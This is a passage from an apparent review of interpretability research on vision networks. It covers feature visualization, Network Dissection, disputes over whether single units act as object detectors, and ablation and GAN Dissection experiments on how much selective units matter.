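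Geirhos and colleagues note that training could easily produce simple functions like their counterexamples, but they leave open how often it does. They also tested whether simpler units are easier to interpret. For 84 units of GoogLeNet, they started from photographs and measured how sharply the optimization path toward a synthetic image turned. People had done better in the prediction task on units whose paths were straighter in the first steps (a rank correlation of −0.36 between the angle and the score). The correlation was weaker over the whole path, and a different measure of straightness showed none, so the evidence is only suggestive.

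The experiment with milder photographs is better evidence about trained networks. Units A and B agree at their extremes and differ in between, where people's predictions became much less accurate. Zimmermann and colleagues' participants had an accurate view of what activated each unit most strongly, but it helped them little with slightly weaker activations. The theorem didn't predict this for trained networks, but it describes what seems to have gone wrong. The theorem also applies to top-activating photographs, and people shown those also did much worse on the milder pairs.

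### Images that stay closer to photographs

The newest methods try to make synthetic images that look natural without relying entirely on a generator. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts a synthetic image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of reference images, rather than maximizing an activation. The references are either random photographs of a class or patches of photographs that strongly activate a hidden unit.

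To do this, the program sorts a channel's activations for the references and for the synthetic image and compares them in order. For example, if an eye-like pattern occurs once in a typical reference, the channel's sorted activations at four positions might be 0, 0, 1 and 5. A synthetic image covered in eyes might give 4, 5, 5 and 5. The squared differences are 16, 25, 16 and 0, and the program reduces them by removing eyes. For hidden units, it also weights the activations by their relevance to the unit, computed with layer-wise relevance propagation, so that the image for a beak unit doesn't include the grass behind the birds.

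The images are much easier to recognize. The table shows how often two networks, ResNet-50 and CLIP, assigned an image to the intended class. The images visualize ResNet-50. CLIP is a separate network that matches images with text.

| Images for ResNet-50 | Recognized by ResNet-50 | Recognized by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method (waves and jitter) | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
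| Real photographs | – | 69.1% |

MACO, a method from 2023, gives the waves that make up an image the strengths they have in a typical photograph and adjusts only their positions. The first row of the table shows that in nearly four out of five cases, the standard method's image scored higher for some other class than for the intended one, even though the method optimized only the intended class's score.

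In a study with 58 people, VITAL's images got better ratings than those of older methods, and participants' descriptions of them, given without any hint, came closer to the class name. For hidden units, participants rated how closely a synthetic image matched the patches that activate the unit most. VITAL had used such patches as its target, so good ratings were expected. Görgün and colleagues also report that VITAL did best in a choice experiment based on an earlier protocol.

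VITAL's main evaluation does not include the similarity test of Geirhos and colleagues, but VITAL would probably do better on it than the standard method. A high score would be weak evidence, though, because VITAL works by making activations resemble those for photographs. A good insertion score is weak evidence for saliency maps from a network trained on insertion for a similar reason. Features that the reference photographs share, such as grass in photographs of cows, can also appear in the generated image unless the relevance scores remove them, and those scores come from an attribution method with its own problems.

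Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, return to a learned prior, but want a range of typical images instead of one extreme. They start from a diffusion model, a generator that turns static into a photograph by removing noise step by step. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that it produces the image *x*, and *s*(*x*) the activation to be explained. Their method, EnergyDPS, aims to draw images with probability

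$$q(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$$

When β is 0, this gives ordinary images, and a larger β favors those with a high activation. Suppose one image in a thousand contains a heart shape and has an activation of 10, while all others have 0. Then β = 1 raises the share of hearts from 0.1% to about 96%. Of all distributions with a given average activation, this one departs least from the original. In practice, the program nudges the image along the gradient of *s* at each denoising step.

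They applied the method to DINOv3, a recent vision network, and visualized features from a transcoder instead of single units. A transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes a layer's computation with a large dictionary of directions. Four people rated sets of four images for 100 features, without knowing which method had made each set. On a scale from 1 to 4, the average rating was 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for a method that steers a diffusion model with text prompts. All three methods had reached similar activations.

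The raters judged whether the four images had a clear common subject. They did not have to predict anything about the feature, and a diffusion model is good at producing clear subjects. In another experiment, the researchers also rewarded agreement with a fixed text prompt. The pictures changed completely, while the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. Very different natural-looking images can therefore produce a high activation, and which one appears depends on the prior. The researchers concede that a preference for natural images may hide evidence that matters to the network but does not look natural.

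The ratings also left out top-activating photographs, the references that had beaten synthetic images for every network in the prediction experiments.

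## Object detectors in individual units

The claim that networks develop object detectors was first based on the photographs that activated a unit most, a kind of evidence that had helped people more than synthesized images did. Much of the later dispute is about how a unit responds to all the other photographs.

### Sixty images per unit

In 2014, Zhou and colleagues studied two AlexNets, one trained to recognize scenes in Places and the other to recognize objects in ImageNet. For each unit, they took the 60 images that activated it most and highlighted the regions where activation was high. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk described what the regions had in common, marked the images that did not fit, and sorted each theme into one of six groups, ranging from simple elements and colors to objects and whole scenes.

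A unit's precision was the share of its images that fit the theme. Zhou and colleagues kept the units with precision above 75%, about 60% of the units in each layer. Colors and simple elements were common in the early layers, and objects in the later ones. The scene network had more object units than the ImageNet network, even though it was trained without object labels. In its last pooling layer, 15 units responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each to a different type. Of the layer's 256 units, 115 did not detect objects.

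The number of units that detected an object correlated more strongly with how often that object was the most informative one for recognizing a scene category (0.84) than with how common it was in a set of annotated scenes (0.54).

A precision of 75% on 60 images is a weak requirement. The worker chooses the theme after seeing the images, and the unit's responses to all other images do not count. Suppose a collection contains 2,000 pictures of lamps. A unit with 50 lamps among its top 60 images has a precision of 83%, even if it does not respond to the other 1,950. Zhou and colleagues did run one test that accounts for misses, in which they compared the regions units marked against the outlines of objects in 8,220 annotated scenes. They described many units' performance as very high.

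### Matching units to labeled pixels

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a standard procedure that needs no human workers. They merged several annotated image collections into one, called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several labels, such as "cat", "leg" and "black".

For each unit *k*, a program runs all the images through the network and finds the threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. It enlarges the activation map to the size of the image and marks the pixels above the threshold. Call the marked pixels $M_k$ and the pixels labeled with concept *c* $L_c$. The score is the intersection over union, summed over the images:

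$$\text{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum|M_k\cap L_c|}{\sum|M_k\cup L_c|}$$

The overlap score is 1 if the two sets of pixels are identical and 0 if they share none. Each unit takes the label of its highest-scoring concept and counts as a detector if that score exceeds 0.04. To rate a whole layer, Bau and colleagues counted how many concepts had at least one detector.

The threshold of 0.04 is very low. If a unit marks 100 pixels, the object covers 100 pixels and they share 8, the union has 192 pixels and the score is 8/192, or 0.042. This unit counts as a detector, though 92% of what it marks lies outside the object and it misses 92% of the object. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls the threshold "surprisingly low" and points out that even the best examples shown score only about 0.30. Bau and colleagues had already said that a different threshold changes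 the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. That justifies using the count to compare networks, but not calling the units detectors.

Still, the 0.04 threshold is at least eight times what chance would give, since a mask covering a random 0.5% of positions would score no more than about 0.005 on average with any concept. But each unit gets the best-matching of 1,197 labels, and some concepts appear in only a few dozen images, so a few of the weakest matches may be luck.

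The fixed size of the mask also limits scores. If sky covers 5% of all pixels, a unit that marks only sky can score at most 0.005/0.05 = 0.1. A concept that covers more than an eighth of the pixels could never have a detector. A low score can therefore mean either that the unit mostly marks other things or that it marks the concept accurately but covers only a small part of it.

Bau and colleagues checked the labels with human raters, who saw 15 highlighted patches per unit and decided whether a phrase described most of them. For the last convolutional layer of AlexNet trained on Places, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of those written by people. For the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. These figures cover only units that people had already found interpretable, 194 of 256 in the last layer. The patches also came from the images that activated each unit most, so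 this check, like the original 60 images, left out weaker activations.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, repeated the procedure on a VGG-16 trained to recognize 365 kinds of scene. They marked the top 1% of positions instead of 0.5%, and replaced the human annotators with a segmentation network, which outlines objects automatically. Among the 512 units of the last convolutional layer, they found matches for 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colors. These are counts of concepts, some of which matched several units. The segmentation network's own agreement with human outlines of objects averaged only 0.234, even though it was trained to produce such outlines, so a single unit should not be expected to score close to 1.

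Their best example is unit 150, which responds to airplanes. The training categories include airfields, hangars and runways but not airplanes. The unit's score is 0.09, about twice the threshold. Bau, Zhu and colleagues then tested the unit on photographs from ImageNet, which the network had not been trained on. They used the unit's strongest activation in each photograph to separate two airplane categories from everything else. The balanced accuracy was 85.6%, where guessing gives 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the airplane photographs above the activation cutoff and the other photographs below it. This is much stronger evidence than a set of top images, because it includes airplanes that the unit misses and comes from a different dataset.

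### Are units better than random directions?

All of this assumes that single units are the right things to label. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) had reported that they were not. A layer's activations for an image *x* form a list, *f*(*x*). A single unit's activation is one entry in that list, while a random direction *v* gives a weighted sum of all the entries, *v* · *f*(*x*). The images with the highest values for a single unit seemed to share a theme, but so did those with the highest values for a random direction. The paper concluded that the meaning is in "the space, rather than the individual units". If so, labeling units would be no more informative than labeling random directions.

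Bau and colleagues tested this by multiplying the 256 activations in AlexNet's last convolutional layer by a random rotation matrix *Q*, which gives 256 new values, each a mixture of all the old ones. A rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it by multiplying by the transpose of *Q*, and the network then produces the same outputs. The rotated layer had 80% fewer detectors than the original. If all directions were equally meaningful, it should have had about as many. Partial rotations also reduced the number, and larger rotations reduced it more.

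Two units are enough to see what a rotation does. Let *a* be the activation of a lamp unit and *b* that of a bed unit, and rotate by 45 degrees. The new values are

$$\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{b-a}{\sqrt2}$$

A lamp with *a* = 4 and a bed with *b* = 4 each give 2.8 on the first value, so it does not distinguish them. The second value is high for a bed alone but zero when an equally strong lamp is also present. Together, the two values still determine *a* and *b* exactly.

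Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and the other on objects. The number of detectors fell in both. They also retrained the top layers, reaching 51.7% accuracy on rotated activations and 51.9% on unrotated ones. A network can evidently classify well without having its concepts aligned with single units.

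They also showed how Szegedy and colleagues could have reached the opposite view. For a few concepts, they compared the best unit with the best direction in the rotated layer. The top images for a rotated "head" direction looked highly consistent, but across the whole dataset the direction matched heads less well than the unit did. Someone looking only at the top images would miss this difference.

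Bau and colleagues compared units only with random directions, so a carefully chosen direction might still match a concept better than any unit does. About a fifth of the detectors also remained after the rotation, so some random directions match concepts too. The units' advantage may come from the ReLU, which acts on each unit separately and so treats the original axes differently from all other directions. Batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations during training, noticeably reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that it lets training rotate the axes more easily.

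### The Monarch butterfly unit

Units can do better than random directions and still be poor object detectors. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) recorded the activations of 5,210 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and first two fully connected layers, using the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. They compared several measures of selectivity on the same units.

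| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the 60 most activating images that belong to the most common class among them |
| Mean activation selectivity (CCMAS) | Difference between the mean activation for the class and for all other images, divided by their sum |
| Recall at perfect precision | Share of the class that activates the unit more than any image from another class does |
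| Maximum informedness | Highest value of recall + specificity − 1 over all classes and thresholds |

The measures give very different results. In the second fully connected layer, 1,487 of 2,239 units had a CCMAS above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. A unit that is inactive for most images can easily have an inflated CCMAS. If only a single photograph of a teapot activates a unit, the mean for all other classes is zero and the score for "teapot" is 1. One real unit scored 0.813 for "maypole" and 0.808 for "chainsaw", but the most common class among its top images was "orangutan".

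Unit 1199 in the first fully connected layer scores well as a Monarch butterfly detector by the older standards. Of its top 60 images, 59 show Monarchs, a precision of 0.98, and its CCMAS is 0.92. But activations for the collection's 1,241 Monarch images span the unit's whole range, and 72 of those images do not activate it at all.

Gale and colleagues stress that only 59 of the 1,241 butterflies lie above the threshold set by the top 60 images, a recall of 5%. A perfect Monarch detector would also have had a recall of 5% at that threshold, because the top 60 can include at most 60 butterflies. The low recall is therefore weak evidence against the unit, but it shows how little of the class the older precision test examined.

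Recall at perfect precision has no such ceiling, so a flawless detector would score 1. The best hidden unit in the sample scored 0.08. It was another Monarch unit, in the second fully connected layer, and had a precision of 0.97. At least one photograph of something else activated it more strongly than 92% of the Monarchs did. One odd photograph can ruin this score, but Gale and colleagues found a similar pattern when they allowed 5% of the images above the threshold to be wrong.

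### What the false alarms mean

Unit 1199 had a maximum informedness of 0.82. This requires a specificity of at least 0.82, so no more than 18% of non-Monarch photographs can be above the corresponding threshold. Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above that threshold were false alarms, but this share depends heavily on how rare Monarchs are and doesn't by itself show that the unit is useless.

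Take a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.92, which give an informedness of 0.82:

| | Monarchs | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| In the collection | 1,241 | 720,295 |
| Above the threshold | about 1,120 | about 57,600 |

The unit's activation is above the threshold for nine out of ten Monarch butterflies and below it for 92% of other images, yet 98% of the images above the threshold are not Monarchs. In a collection of 1,241 Monarchs and 1,241 other images, the same recall and specificity would produce about 1,120 correct detections and 100 false alarms, so only 8% of the images above the threshold would not be Monarchs.

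The airplane unit in VGG-16 would also raise more false alarms than correct detections when airplanes are rare. If its balanced accuracy of 85.6% comes from a recall and a specificity of 85.6% each, then among 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 200 of which show airplanes, the unit would detect about 171 airplanes and raise about 14,400 false alarms.

Whether this counts against a unit depends on the claim. Even with 98% false alarms, the unit has some connection with Monarchs, because they are still about eleven times as common above the threshold as in the whole collection. But "Monarch butterfly" is wrong nearly every time as a description of what the unit signals. A detector for one class in a thousand needs a specificity well above 99%, so 92% is far too low.

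The butterfly test could miss real detectors because Gale and colleagues chose the classes from ImageNet's list. A unit that detects butterflies in general, or orange and black patterns, would fail as a Monarch detector. The researchers therefore also tested units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that Network Dissection had labeled "bus". They used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, of which 300 belonged to three classes of bus, and this time counted the buses among the top 100.

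| Network (training data) and unit | IoU for "bus" | Mean activation, buses | Mean activation, others | Buses in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (Places), unit 20 | 0.15 | 157.6 | 15.2 | 53 |
| GoogLeNet (Places), unit 824 | 0.17 | 41.0 | 11.8 | 27 |
| GoogLeNet (ImageNet), unit 582 | 0.08 | 125.7 | 22.0 | 58 |
| GoogLeNet (ImageNet), unit 494 | 0.11 | 72.5 | 22.8 | 0 |

All 49 bus units had a higher mean activation for buses than for other images, but none had more than 58 buses among the 100 images that activated it most. Eight of the 25 bus units in the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet had no buses in their top 100. Some apparent errors may be photographs with an unlabeled bus in the background, since ImageNet gives each photograph only one label, but this is unlikely to explain a top 100 with no labeled buses.

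Unit 494 probably responds to something that buses share with other objects. The training histories that Zhou, Bau and colleagues followed support this interpretation. Two units matched "road" before they matched "car" and "airplane". When the researchers retrained an ImageNet network on scenes, one unit switched from matching white dogs to matching waterfalls. Among the 117 units whose label changed, the new concept resembled the old one in shape, texture or color for 96, but was a similar type of object for only 13.

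### People's ratings of synthesized images

Gale and colleagues also asked people whether units looked like object detectors. They used a generator to synthesize 100 images for each of 3,299 AlexNet units and showed each unit's images in a 10 × 10 grid. Five or six people judged whether the images in each grid had an object, animal or place in common. A common color or texture did not count.

| Layer | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" | Named object matched the class of the most activating image |
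|---|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional | 21.7% | 4.3% | 34.1% |
| First fully connected | 21.0% | 3.1% | 23.3% |
| Output | 71.2% | 59.3% | 95.4% |

The last column covers only the units in the column before it. The output layer is a useful control because each of its units stands for a known category. Even there, people failed to agree on an object for two units in five, so the images partly explain the low numbers in the hidden layers. The drop from 59% to about 4% is still too large for the images alone to explain. Everyone saw dogs in the images for one convolutional unit, and the photograph that activated it most showed a retriever, but the class with the highest CCMAS was "monitor".

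These percentages are far below the 60% of units that passed in 2014. The two studies measured different things, because the 2014 workers saw real photographs and could name any theme, including "blue" or "vertical lines".

### The weak claim and the strong one

Gale and colleagues concede that what counts as an "object detector" depends partly on how the term is defined. One standard they consider reasonable requires a unit to have, at some threshold, more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. They found no units in the hidden layers that met this standard. Units in other kinds of networks can meet much stricter standards. Some recurrent networks, which process words or letters in sequence, have developed units that respond more to every instance of one letter than to anything else, but those networks were tiny and had a different task.

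The claim that single units *reliably detect* objects failed for the units and networks in these tests. The weaker claim, that training on scenes produces units correlated with unlabeled objects far above chance, has survived. The best evidence for it comes from the critics' own test, where buses made up 0.3% of the photographs but 53% of the 100 that most activated one VGG-16 unit, even though the network had never seen a bus label. Whether the network needs these units is a separate question, which researchers have tested by switching them off.

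### Neurons in vision transformers

Later work on vision transformers mostly supports the weaker claim. Oikarinen and Weng's *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) labels neurons without annotated pixels, using CLIP to score how well each word in a long list fits each image. It gives each neuron the word that fits the images that activate it most but doesn't fit most other images. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet's object labels, the most interpretable neurons responded to places such as kitchens and highways. This mirrors the 2014 result, in which a network trained on places had developed units for objects.

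Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, applied the method to ResNet-50 and to every layer of four vision transformers with 768 neurons per layer. Color labels dominated the first layers, texture labels were most common in the early and middle layers, and labels for objects, animals and plants became dominant toward the end. The number of different labels roughly doubled from the early layers to the late ones. In the first layer of one transformer, 19 neurons had the label "green". ResNet-50 showed a similar progression, although its early units receive input from only a small patch of the image and a transformer's first layer can already combine information from the whole image.

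This is good evidence about the order in which kinds of concept appear, but not about how many neurons are interpretable. Dorszewski and colleagues kept only neurons whose match was above the average for their layer, so 300 to 350 of the 768 neurons in a typical layer passed regardless of match quality. The labels are also based on the images that activate each neuron most, so a "violin" neuron could keep its label even if it missed most violins, as the Monarch units missed most Monarchs.

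In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared neurons with directions learned by a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated a mix of visualizations of both kinds without knowing which was which. Both groups found the learned directions clearly more interpretable than the neurons in every layer. This is compatible with Bau and colleagues' finding that units in AlexNet were more interpretable than random directions, because a sparse autoencoder's directions are learned, not random. In these transformers, at least, Szegedy and colleagues seem to have been partly right that the activation space holds meaning that single units do not show.

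## Whether selective units matter to the network

The airplane unit in VGG-16 separates airplane photographs from others fairly well, but that does not show that the network uses it. To find out, researchers ablate units and measure how the output changes.

### Switching units off

In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) asked whether the units that respond most selectively to one class are also the most important to the network. They used a selectivity index from neuroscience, the mean-activation measure that Gale and colleagues later found easy to inflate. The index runs from 0, for a unit that responds equally to every class, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one. A unit that scores 0.35 is about twice as active for the class that activates it most as for the rest.

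Morcos and colleagues ablated a unit by setting its activation to zero at every position for every image, without changing any weights. They then measured how much the network's error on test images increased. Fixing a unit at its average activation instead harmed their networks' performance more, so the result depends on what replaces the activation, much as the deletion test for saliency maps depends on what replaces a pixel.

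They also switched off more and more units in random order while tracking accuracy. Networks that had memorized shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster than networks trained on correct ones. They then compared 200 networks with the same design, all trained on the correct labels of CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten categories. The five that did best on new images withstood the loss of units better than the five that did worst. Networks that generalize well apparently rely less on any small set of units.

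The dispute began when Morcos and colleagues compared each unit's selectivity with the damage caused by removing it. In a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation was 0.095, close to zero. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, removing a selective unit did no more harm than removing an unselective one. They concluded that highly selective units might harm a network, and that research based on such units, or on activation maximization, "may be misleading".

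Most of the negative correlation between selectivity and importance came from the early layers, and the later ones showed no relationship. This is less strange than it sounds, because an edge unit in an early layer is useful for every class, so losing it probably does more harm than losing a unit that responds mainly to one class. Object detectors mostly appear in the late layers, where selectivity simply did not predict importance. The researchers also noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as edges or parts.

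### Accuracy class by class

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated this kind of ablation but recorded accuracy for each class separately. One unit in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene responds to beds. Switching it off lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy for "youth hostel" fell by 23 points and for "bedroom" by 15. Switching off a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy for "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the units in that layer, switching off that unit alone lowered accuracy for at least one class by over 10 points.

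Averaging explains how both papers can be right. Take a network with 1,000 classes and equally many test images for each. If losing a unit cuts one class from 80% to 30% and leaves the others unchanged, overall accuracy falls by

$$\frac{80-30}{1000}=0.05\ \text{points}$$

Removing a second unit lowers accuracy on every class by 0.1 points, and therefore overall accuracy by 0.1 points, so this unit looks twice as important as the first. Overall accuracy therefore favors units with small effects on many classes over units with a large effect on one. For the bed unit, the losses for "youth hostel" and "bedroom" contribute (23 + 15)/365, or about 0.1 points, which is roughly half of the total drop. Accuracy on some classes also rises a little when a unit is removed, which offsets part of the losses on other classes.

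Almost any change to a network will cause a large drop in accuracy for the worst-hit of 365 classes, so Zhou and colleagues needed a control. They rotated the layer's activations at random, as in the experiment with Network Dissection, and ablated the resulting directions instead of units. This reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class less than ablating units did. They also tried to predict which class would lose the most accuracy when a unit was ablated, using the unit's selectivity for each class or its match with labeled concepts. In networks they had not used to fit the predictor, their predictions were correct about 38% of the time. Because there were 365 classes to choose from, this is good evidence that what a unit responds to is related to what the network uses it for.

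It is weaker evidence that *more* selective units matter more. In their review *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) put the correlation between selectivity and the largest drop in accuracy for any class at about −0.22 (negative because a drop counts as a negative change), which accounts for about 5% of the variation. They noted that some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

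Removing a small group of units has a much larger effect than removing a single one. Zhou and colleagues removed, one after another, the units whose removal most reduced accuracy for a given class. Accuracy for that class fell by 28 points on average after five removals and by more than 40 after ten. Removing randomly chosen units had almost no effect.

In 2020, Bau and colleagues ran a stricter version on the VGG-16 that contains the airplane unit. They ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one impaired recognition of a class on training images, then measured the effect of removing groups of units on new images. For "ski resort", the four most important units respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

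| Units left on | Telling ski resorts from other scenes | Naming the scene out of 365 |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the top 4 | 64.0% | – |
| All but the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

The pattern seen for ski resorts held on average across all 365 classes. Removing a class's top 20 units reduced the network's accuracy at recognizing that class to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 units lowered it by only 3.6 points.

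The researchers chose these units because removing them damaged the network's accuracy, so the table shows that each class depends on a few units, whatever those units respond to. A second finding links importance to recognizable objects. Units that ranked among the four most important for many classes matched labeled concepts better than units that mattered to one class or none. A unit for snow or trees can help the network recognize many kinds of scene, which is another reason selectivity for a single class is a poor guide to importance.

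Adversarial attacks provide similar evidence. Bau and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a ski resort so that the network classified it as a bedroom. The change lowered the activations of units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and raised those of units for beds, heads and sofas. Across 1,000 such attacks, the units whose activations changed most were those that ablation had identified as important to the original or the new class.

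### Copies, layers and compensation

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, offered another explanation for the negative correlation. They trained dozens of small fully connected networks and removed units in order of selectivity, first across the whole network and then one layer at a time. Selectivity predicted importance poorly across the whole network, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but within a single layer of a ReLU network, the more selective units usually mattered more.

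Such a reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Suppose two first-layer units have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and removing them lowers accuracy by 4 and 5 points, respectively. Two second-layer units have selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. In each layer the more selective unit matters more, but in the pooled data the more selective units matter less, because the second-layer units are both more selective and less important to accuracy.

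This can only be part of the explanation, because Morcos and colleagues had also looked at layers separately and found the negative correlation within the early ones. Their networks were convolutional and mostly used batch normalization. Amjad and colleagues found a weak relationship within layers in networks with batch normalization.

Their networks also had many spare units. In one layer of 500, about 100 of the most informative units were enough for full accuracy, yet making the network useless required removing about 250. Removing any one of those 250 would reveal very little.

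Redundancy can make a unit look either useless or indispensable. For example, suppose two units each have an activation of 4 when the image shows a dog and 0 otherwise, and the next layer adds them and classifies the image as a dog if the sum exceeds a threshold.

| Threshold | Both on (sum 8) | One off (sum 4) | Both off (sum 0) | What single-unit ablation suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Dog | Dog | No dog | Neither unit matters |
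| 5 | Dog | No dog | No dog | Each unit is essential |

With a threshold of 3, the network depends entirely on the signal, but ablating one unit at a time never shows this. With a threshold of 5, each unit seems irreplaceable, even though the other holds the same information and doubling the remaining unit's weight would repair the damage. Similarly, engineers shrink networks by deleting many units and then retraining the rest, which often restores the accuracy.

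Units can also matter in combination. Amjad and colleagues give the example of two on-off units, where an image belongs to the class exactly when one unit is on and the other is off. Each unit is equally active for both classes, so its selectivity is zero, but the network needs both units to determine the class.

Ablation also changes the input to every later layer. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare this with experiments on zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one brain region immediately stops the birds' song, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits, so the immediate effect exaggerated the region's own role. In some artificial networks, later components partly compensate for a missing one. The measured effect of an ablation therefore includes both the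 unit's own contribution and the rest of the network's response to its removal.

### Training networks without selective units

Even a perfect ablation experiment would concern only the finished network, whose other weights developed with the unit in place. It could not show whether a network has to develop selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested this by changing the training. They added the average selectivity index of all units below the output layer, $\mu_{SI}$, to the quantity that training minimizes:

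$$\text{loss}=\text{classification error}-\alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

A negative α penalizes selectivity and a positive α rewards it. The researchers trained 20 networks for each setting. They trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, and two other architectures on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Reduction in mean selectivity | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.6-fold | +2.0 points |
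| ResNet18 | 3-fold | None detected |
| ResNet20 | 2.5-fold | None |
| ResNet20 | About 20-fold | About −2 points |
| VGG-16 variant | 5-fold | −0.5 points |
| VGG-16 variant | 10-fold | About −1 point |

In the first row, accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6% while mean selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22. Even the smallest reward for selectivity lowered ResNet18's accuracy, and a large one brought it down to about 25%.

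A network could avoid the penalty by spreading each selective signal over several units, as a rotation does. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the most selective weighted combinations of units. These combinations also became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they hardly changed. The networks seem to have kept much of their class-selective signal close to the output but moved it off the individual units.

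These experiments and the ski resort experiment address different questions. A trained network may become much worse at recognizing ski resorts without its snow unit, while another network, trained under a penalty, recognizes them just as well without having a unit like it. An engineer can use the first result to understand that particular network. The second is evidence against the idea that convolutional networks *must* rely on selective units.

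A later study limits the second result. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked ResNet-50 networks as they trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in the first few passes through the data, then fell in all but the last group of layers. Penalizing selectivity in the early and middle layers from the start made the network significantly less accurate, but starting the penalty after five passes made little difference. Selective units in those layers may therefore be left over from a stage of training in which they were useful. The loss of accuracy from the early penalty conflicts with the gain that Leavitt and Morcos reported for ResNet18, and nobody has established whether the network, the dataset or the choice of layers explains the difference.

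Ranadive and colleagues also ablated units at different points in training. At every point they tested, removing the most selective units did less harm than removing random ones in the early and middle layers, but more harm in the last group of layers. Class-selective units therefore matter to that network near its output.

### Removing trees and adding doors

Accuracy is a crude measure of what a unit does, because it shows only whether the answer was right. Image generators allow a more direct test. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. It is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish its pictures from real photographs. The generator's units activate before the picture exists, so a "tree unit" cannot be detecting trees in it but may help draw them.

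Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, switched sets of units off by setting them to zero, and on by setting them to a fixed high value. A segmentation network then marked the pixels that showed a given object. They defined the effect of a set of units *U* on an object *c* as

$$\delta_{U\to c}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[s_c(x_{\text{on}})\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[s_c(x_{\text{off}})\bigr]$$

where $s_c$ is 1 if the object appears at the tested position and 0 if not, and 𝔼 is the average over many pictures and positions. If a door appears at 6% of positions with the units on and at 1% with them off, the effect is 5 points. Trying every set of 20 units out of 512 is impossible, so the researchers gave each unit a dial from 0 to 1 and let an optimizer find the settings with the largest effect, with a penalty for turning up too many.

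In pictures of conference rooms, switching off a set of 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which set was chosen. Tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. The researchers suspect that the generator treats chairs as a fixed part of a conference room. Windows were similarly hard to remove from bedrooms. However, redundancy would produce the same result, since more than 20 units may contribute to the chairs.

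In a later experiment on pictures of churches, Bau and colleagues chose the 20 units whose activations best matched the location of trees, without considering the units' effects. Switching these units off removed 53.3% of tree pixels across 10,000 pictures. Buildings stayed intact, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. Because the units were chosen only for their match with trees, this is better evidence than the ski resort experiment that a unit's match with an object can reveal its role. The match has limits, however, as almost half of the tree pixels remained.

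Switching on 20 door units added doors to the churches, but hardly ever in implausible places such as the sky or a tree. The same activations produced doors of different sizes and styles on different buildings. Later layers evidently suppress a door that does not fit, so the units do not control doors by themselves.

The method also improved the generator's pictures. In about ten minutes, a person looking through the pictures that most activated each unit found 20 units associated with visible flaws. Ablating them improved a standard realism score from 43.2 to 27.1 (lower is better), while ablating 20 random units left it unchanged. People judged the repaired pictures more realistic than the originals 72% of the time.

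### Claims that an experiment could refute

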